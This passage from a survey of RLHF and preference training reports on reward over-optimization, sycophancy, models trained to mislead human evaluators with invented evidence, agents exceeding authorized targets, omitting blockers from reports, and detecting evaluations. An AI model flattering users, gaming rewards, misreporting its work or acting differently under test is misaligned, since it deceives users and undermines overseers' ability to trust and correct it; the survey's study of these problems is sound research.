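| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

Training with either reward model improved general answer quality and performance on open-ended requirements, but made the model worse at exact constraints. Training with checklists avoided this loss, though it added only 0.1 points to the strict IFEval score. Under loose scoring, the model trained with Skywork's labels did slightly better than the starting model. Much of its loss under strict scoring may therefore have come from bold text or extra opening and closing lines, which people often like but which can break an exact instruction.

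On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM were better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. Their weakness on constraints therefore does not mean they modeled preferences poorly. Raters may prefer a clear answer that exceeds a word limit, so a reward model may learn not to penalize going over the limit.

These experiments suggest that training on preferences works well for getting a model to attempt the right task and write an answer that people find useful, but works poorly for teaching exact requirements, especially counts, positions and combinations of several rules. InstructGPT, which did learn from human comparisons, also had trouble meeting combined constraints and writing a set number of sentences.

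These experiments provide less direct evidence against human preferences, because models supplied many of the preference labels. Peng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B identified the better of two answers only 31.5% of the time when the worse one broke a hard constraint. That is below chance, presumably because the model often detected no difference between the answers. Programs were right 60.6% of the time. A person who counts the words might do much better than QwQ-32B, but ordinary preference labelling does not require counting.

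## Theory and experiments on what the preference signal leaves out

Raters comparing two answers rarely count the words and often don't check the facts. A reward model can't learn about a quality that raters ignored, and it will learn to reward any irrelevant feature they liked. Theory gives some idea of how much comparisons can determine and how far a policy can safely optimize the resulting score. Experiments with raters show which irrelevant features get rewarded.

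### What comparisons can determine

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, comparisons can't detect a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt. If the data are perfect, they determine everything else. Suppose two reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, predict the same choices for every pair of answers to a prompt. Pick any one answer $y_0$. The two functions must agree on how much better or worse each answer is than $y_0$, so

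$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + [r'(x,y_0)-r(x,y_0)].$$

The bracket is the same for every $y$, so the two functions differ by one constant for that prompt. The constant does no harm in training because it shifts the reward of every answer equally, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But it makes scores for different prompts hard to compare, so a higher average score on cooking questions than on tax questions is no evidence that the model is better at cooking.

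The argument holds only if the comparisons connect all the answers. Suppose raters compared short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. Adding 5 points to the reward of every long answer would fit the data equally well, so the data can't show whether long answers are better than short ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons will still score one group higher, but only because of how the network generalizes.

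Liu and colleagues make the same point for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. A comparison then depends only on $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]$. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness drops out and we can't estimate it from the data. Likewise, comparisons of written answers to written prompts never vary how well an answer matches a picture, so we can't use them to estimate the weight on that match.

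### What generalization bounds assume

Theorists use the word coverage for how well the answers in the data represent the answers that matter. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define it through the covariance matrix $V(\pi)$ of the features of a policy's answers. The coverage number is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi_0),$$

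where $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy's answers have ten times the variance of the starting model's in some direction, $C$ is at least 10. A high number means poor coverage.

Kim and colleagues prove that a learner with only $n$ comparisons of the starting model's answers can't, in the worst case, reduce its error, measured as a KL divergence, faster than roughly $C/n$. If the learner collects fresh comparisons after each update, bringing the policy's parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, rather than the $C/\varepsilon^2$ needed with a fixed dataset. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 5 and 10,000. Fresh comparisons help because each update produces answers closer to the ideal ones, which makes the next comparisons more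 informative. This fits Anthropic's controlled experiment, in which including replies from newer models gave a better assistant for the same number of comparisons.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the ideal policy belongs to a simple class. Each batch must also be larger than a threshold set by coverage, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the ideal policy.

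Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound how far a policy trained on $n$ prompts falls short of the best one across all prompts. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. They assume that the part of any answer's features not covered by the training prompts shrinks as the number of prompts grows, that the reward is linear in known features, and that training uses the true reward. The result helps explain why a policy can carry over to new prompts when its reward is right, but it gives no guarantee when a reward model has been trained into scoring long answers too highly.

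### The over-optimization law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized harder and harder against an imperfect reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and optimized policies against the smaller models.

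Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues found that

$$\text{true gain} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ how quickly the errors of the reward model catch up. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at $d = a/b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the law gives:

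| $d$ | KL divergence | Number of samples $n$ | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Six samples give three quarters of the best possible gain. Beyond 147 samples, drawing more makes the chosen answer worse, although its score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where $d$ is about 3.2. The last row of the table is beyond that range.

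For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d\,(a - b\ln d)$, with different values of $a$ and $b$. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement or damage, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty didn't increase the true quality reached at a given distance. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

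Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger didn't make over-optimization noticeably worse.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be more systematic. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is the coverage problem again. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

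### What later work confirms and amends

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4 win rate. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about as well as the formula, so the finding that quality rises and then falls is better established than the exact formula.

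Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that, whatever the training method,

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

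where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller term, the limit is $1.41\,\sigma d$, which matches the straight-line start of the earlier law. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit without more comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each one, they found the number of samples that gave the highest true quality. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit this peak well ($R^2 = 0.992$), plain $\ln M$ fit almost as well (0.990), and a straight line in $M$ fit poorly (0.571). If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 11%. The pattern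 persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

The experiments behind both laws used a reward model in place of people, so they measure how well a small model copies a large one and leave out any gap between what raters choose and what users need. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. The early summarization experiments show that the basic pattern also occurs with people, since labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less as optimization continued.

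### Length

Answers usually get longer after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement the added length explains. They trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets, sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, so that no gain within a group could come from a large change in length. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target.

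| Source of preferences | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO win rate over SFT | Length-only PPO win rate over SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT, human labels on long answers to questions | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange votes on technical answers | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, automatically generated preferences on conversations | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

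On these datasets, the learned reward models did no better than a rule about length. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable, though, because few answers after PPO were as short as the SFT answers. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%.

Extra words alone do not explain the length-only result. On WebGPT, the answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard PPO answers, and still beat SFT. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may have their own length bias.

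The reward models exaggerated a fairly mild bias toward longer answers in the data. Always picking the longer answer agrees with the WebGPT labels only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model seems to have learned this easy pattern first and learned the rest less well.

Several corrections made answers shorter, with mixed effects on quality. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On StackExchange, the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model (148 tokens) and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. The same balancing failed on WebGPT, where it left the reward model close to chance, and on RLCD, where the correlation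 with length hardly changed and the answers got worse.

In the 2024 experiments with DPO-type methods, adding a length correction to the training objective also didn't eliminate over-optimization, which may even have got worse. The correction did change the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

### Confident tone

Raters also trust answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarize news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table excludes refusals.

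| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, exactly reversing the order. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks aren't a neutral standard, but a gap of 22 points is hard to explain by bias in those checks.

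A single overall score hides the problem. In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source had much less effect. Perceived assertiveness correlated with the overall rating at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because good answers can also sound confident.

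It is less certain whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the comparisons Anthropic had collected for its assistant. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts their finding that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. This preference remained after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues also found that optimizing against preference models sometimes made answers less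 truthful.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference changes a model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. Under the optimal RLHF policy, the probability of agreeing becomes

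$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one, and $\beta = 0.05$. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^2 = 7.4$, and the optimal policy agrees 65% of the time. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer in only 52.5% of comparisons. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can make a model agree much more often. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero and remains zero.

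A majority of raters preferring agreement isn't always enough to cause this. When optimization is weak, whether the model shifts toward agreement or correction depends on the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in three quarters of these pairs but only 10% of the time in the rest. The average is $0.75 \times 0.41 - 0.25 \times 2.20 = -0.24$, so a reward model that fits these choices will favour correction.

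Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." They sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Across the whole set, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

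These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, so it would be too strong to say that RLHF always teaches flattery, but there were enough exceptions to matter. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake they are judging. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to feedback from ordinary users, which has been linked to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

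### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a 7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B coding model wrote programs for competition problems. The researchers trained both models with PPO. 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged the outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing which came from the trained models.

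| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong judgements by evaluators, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model fitted to people's ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
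| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

Approval went up in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The trained coding model wrote less readable programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

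Evaluators had three minutes per question, far too little to read 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Someone with an hour would catch more. The programming reward also didn't come from human labels. The researchers chose it because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, and it matched the evaluators' judgements almost as well as they matched one another's. The experiment is therefore good evidence about tasks that raters can't check properly, but weaker evidence about requests whose success is easy to judge, such as changing the tone of an email.

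### Ensembles, penalties and better instructions

One common defence against over-optimization is to train several reward models and score an answer by the lowest of their scores, or to subtract points when the scores differ. An answer that one model scores too highly may get a lower score from another. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that they help, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it. Shared errors would explain why some exploitation remains. Five reward models trained on the same raters' choices will probably all overrate confident answers, so even the lowest score will be too high.

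A known bias can be corrected more directly. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops RLHF from making agreement more common, $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$. In the example above, the penalty is 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage. They didn't train a model with it, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling by subtracting a similar signal. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

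Better instructions for raters have a measurable but limited effect. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who had just worked through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people without the list, so a checklist can change what a preference measures. The instructions for the list also told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but workers doing this kind of checking still reported errors in only 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers reported them in 20.3%. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators bonuses for correct judgements, but RLHF still made the evaluators less accurate. More time, expertise or outside evidence would probably help more than further guidance.

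### How much of the gain survives

Much of the improvement remains after correcting for length. In OpenAI's summarization study, the RLHF model kept about two thirds of its lead over SFT. If the same proportion held in AlpacaFarm, PPO would keep about 7 of its 11 points, or perhaps fewer because the answers there lengthened so much. Tülu 3's length-corrected AlpacaEval score still nearly tripled after DPO, although models supplied both the preference labels and the evaluation verdicts. The StackExchange result is also encouraging because preference training produced answers that were both shorter and better liked.

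No comparable correction exists for tone or agreement. These biases probably matter less for instruction following than for accuracy, because a rater can usually see whether an answer is a poem or a list of headlines, however confident it sounds. Checks run by a program aren't affected by tone, and preference training still brought small gains on them in the Tülu 3 experiments, though partly through practice on the same kinds of constraint. RLHF probably does make models attempt the requested task more often, but raw win rates probably overstate the improvement, perhaps by a third or more when answers also got longer.

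Claims about truthfulness deserve much more caution when they rest on raters' judgements. On tasks with a source text in the prompt, OpenAI's labelers found invented information about half as often in InstructGPT's outputs as in GPT-3's. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors of this kind, reporting them in 5% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 15%. OpenAI's labelers had more training, and such a large difference between the models is unlikely to come entirely from labeling errors. The true rates could still be well above the reported ones, and the gap between the two models could be smaller than reported if InstructGPT's mistakes were harder to notice.

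## Evidence from deployed assistants

Products with hundreds of millions of users reveal problems that experiments miss. If an assistant fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, a 500-prompt test has only a 5% chance of catching the failure, but 500 million people having one conversation each would encounter it 50,000 times.

Public use provides much less evidence about what RLHF causes. A product update usually changes the training data, several rewards and the standing instructions together, and companies rarely release the same assistant without RLHF for comparison. Even a randomized trial measures only the combined effect of all the differences between two versions. Evidence from products is therefore mostly about side effects.

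### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

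OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". He compared the longer one that followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). According to the second post, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with a weighted set of reward signals. These covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked the answers.

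The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

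A simple weighted sum shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be the weight on user feedback:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

Suppose the main signal scores a correcting answer 0.3 higher than an agreeing one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w = 0.1$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the correcting answer leads by $0.27 - 0.05 = 0.22$. With $w = 0.4$, the agreeing answer leads by $0.20 - 0.18 = 0.02$, so changing the weight alone makes training reward agreement. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights or said what the main signal consisted of.

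Thumbs data also differ from the comparisons that labelers made for InstructGPT. A user rates one answer without seeing an alternative, and usually before finding out whether the advice was good. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to warm praise for a poor business plan long before losing money on it. The signal is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

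Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model in a randomized trial seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward and could share its bias. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluation and trial results, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

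After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly, and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to consider blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing.

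OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence that a reward based on what users like can fail in a real product, as laboratory studies of sycophancy would predict. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI published no results for the update without that reward and noted that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The older version OpenAI restored had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the failure came from a particular mix of rewards.

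### Preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is the best-known public leaderboard based on human votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for neither. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each model a single score. On their scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them that are not ties.

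Unlike OpenAI's labelers, these voters wrote the prompts and know what they wanted. But they are volunteers who can ask anything, and like other raters they tend to favour long answers, especially ones with many headings and lists.

In August 2024, the operators published a correction for this in a post called *Does Style Matter?*. They added differences in style to the formula for the probability that model A wins:

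$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma^\top z\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, and $z$ records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the scores. The difference in length is divided by the sum of the two lengths, so answers of 900 and 300 tokens give $600/1200 = 0.5$. If the weight on length were 0.5, the longer answer would get a bonus of 0.25 and win 56% of votes against an equally good shorter one. The regression attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model's score.

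Length had about eight times the weight of any other feature. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the rankings, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down. Some of those models' original positions therefore reflected presentation. The correction can go too far, though, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as including a step the other answer left out. It also doesn't remove any advantage gained from a confident or flattering tone.

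A model tuned for human preference can rank far above its released counterpart on a leaderboard based on user votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later entered at about 32nd place. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model for human preference. Meta did not publish enough about the two versions to show which part of the tuning caused the gap.

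The most detailed criticism came the same month from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release, and argued that large companies could try many versions and publish only the best result. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, training on a mix with 70% arena data raised a model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

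The operators replied that any developer may test models privately and that they publish scores only for publicly available models. They also objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment did not show the same gain in human votes.

Private testing distorts a ranking more when the top version wins by chance than when voters really prefer it. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error of about 10 points, the best will appear about 20 points better than it is, and new votes after release will remove that advantage. If voters really prefer the winner, it will keep its lead. The ranking would then reflect the votes accurately, but the developer would have optimized for the voters' tastes, including any that have little to do with following instructions.

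### Instruction following in current system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. Much of the material in OpenAI's recent cards is about models that work as agents, for which following instructions often means staying within limits on what they may do. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. The chapter on hallucinations includes the model's performance on cases that users flagged.

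Some of the reported improvements are large. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be above zero. After 100 trials with no failures, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is closer to real use than invented prompts are, but the flags cover only behaviour that the monitoring detects. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could come from missed cases.

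The next release showed why a single score for instruction following would be misleading. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

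If a user asks for a summary of three sales files and the model can open only two, it could summarize those two clearly, take no forbidden action, and still leave the user believing that the figures are complete. A rater who saw only the summary might well prefer it to one that opened with an apology about the missing file. OpenAI has not established that preference training caused the omissions, but raters making ordinary comparisons would have trouble catching this fault.

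OpenAI now tests for it under the name "blocker deception", which has its own section in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November. The September card covered deception in coding and with a broken search tool, but had no section by this name. Developers add tests as they notice new faults, which makes successive cards more informative but harder to compare.

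Another difficulty is that models can detect when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that the newer model has become worse. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would score too well, but how much worse it would behave in ordinary use is unknown.

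Early reactions from users were less favourable than the workplace results. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative and that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Reactions collected by a newsletter are not a representative sample, and they can't be used to separate the effects of human preferences, AI graders and other training.

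Published scores also depend on the settings a developer chooses. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) cites a disclaimer in the GPT-6 Astra announcement that each score is the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. A customer who uses one fixed level may get worse results on some tasks. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

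### How much human preference data developers still use

The openly documented training recipes of 2025 rely heavily on AI feedback and verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such recipe in unusual detail. The company trained its helpfulness reward model on about 66,000 pairs of answers, using preference labels from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the developers used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit the reward model. Programs that checked mathematics, code and logic supplied much of the remaining reward.

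Some other training recipes still use human preferences. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward for general tasks: rules, a model that compares the answer with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preference data for questions without a reference. Alibaba used rules for instruction following and format, and the preference model for broader qualities such as helpfulness. It did not publish the number of human comparisons or the weight of each reward, so the report doesn't show how much human preferences mattered.

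People also influence recipes that rely on AI feedback, since they write the principles, rubrics and example verdicts that model judges apply to many answers. A count of human comparisons would not include this work. A recipe with no new human comparisons may also still depend on older ones that were used to train the models supplying its labels.

Companies disclose the least about the leading commercial assistants. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists data that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" among the sources for GPT-5.2, but gives no amounts. These data could be demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or ordinary conversations. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update confirms that user ratings entered the reward directly, but doesn't give their number or weight. Human feedback remained part of OpenAI's training in 2025, but outsiders cannot calculate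 its share or tell how much of a current assistant's instruction following depends on it.

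## Tests of whether instruction following survives added speech or images

Training a text model to accept speech or images can damage its ability to follow instructions. In the most direct test of this so far, losses ranged from about 4% to 55%. Most of the difference between models seems to come from how developers trained them to process speech.

### How an encoder connects to a text model

The usual design has three parts. An encoder turns a recording or picture into a sequence of vectors. A small network, called a projector or adapter, converts these into the kind of vectors that the text model, or backbone, uses for its tokens. The backbone then processes them along with the text of the request. *Alignment Is All You Need* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses 6 to 13 vectors per second of sound, so a ten-second recording takes up as much space as 60 to 130 tokens. *MLAN* (Tu, Ni and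 colleagues, 2024) uses an image encoder that produces 576 vectors per picture.

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector, $x$ for the recording, $i$ for the written instruction and $y$ for the example answer. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid P(E(x)),\, i,\, y_{<t}\big),$$

which is the ordinary SFT loss with the recording as an extra input. Developers can update the projector alone, but many update the backbone too, because this usually improves scores on speech or image tasks.

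Updating the backbone can overwrite earlier behaviour because the loss covers only the answers in the new data. Suppose every training example that asks for a transcript gives a plain one as the answer. Training then makes plain transcripts more likely after any similar request. If no example asks for capital letters, the loss doesn't rise when the model starts to ignore that instruction.

Many developers try to limit the damage with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

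$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$, $r$ is their width, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The original weights are preserved, but the model's behaviour depends on the corrected weights, so it can still change a great deal.

### Speech-IFEval

*Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) tested seven speech models with written instructions that included constraints unrelated to the recording, such as writing the transcript in capital letters only. A model that gets every word wrong can still pass, so the test separates instruction following from speech recognition.

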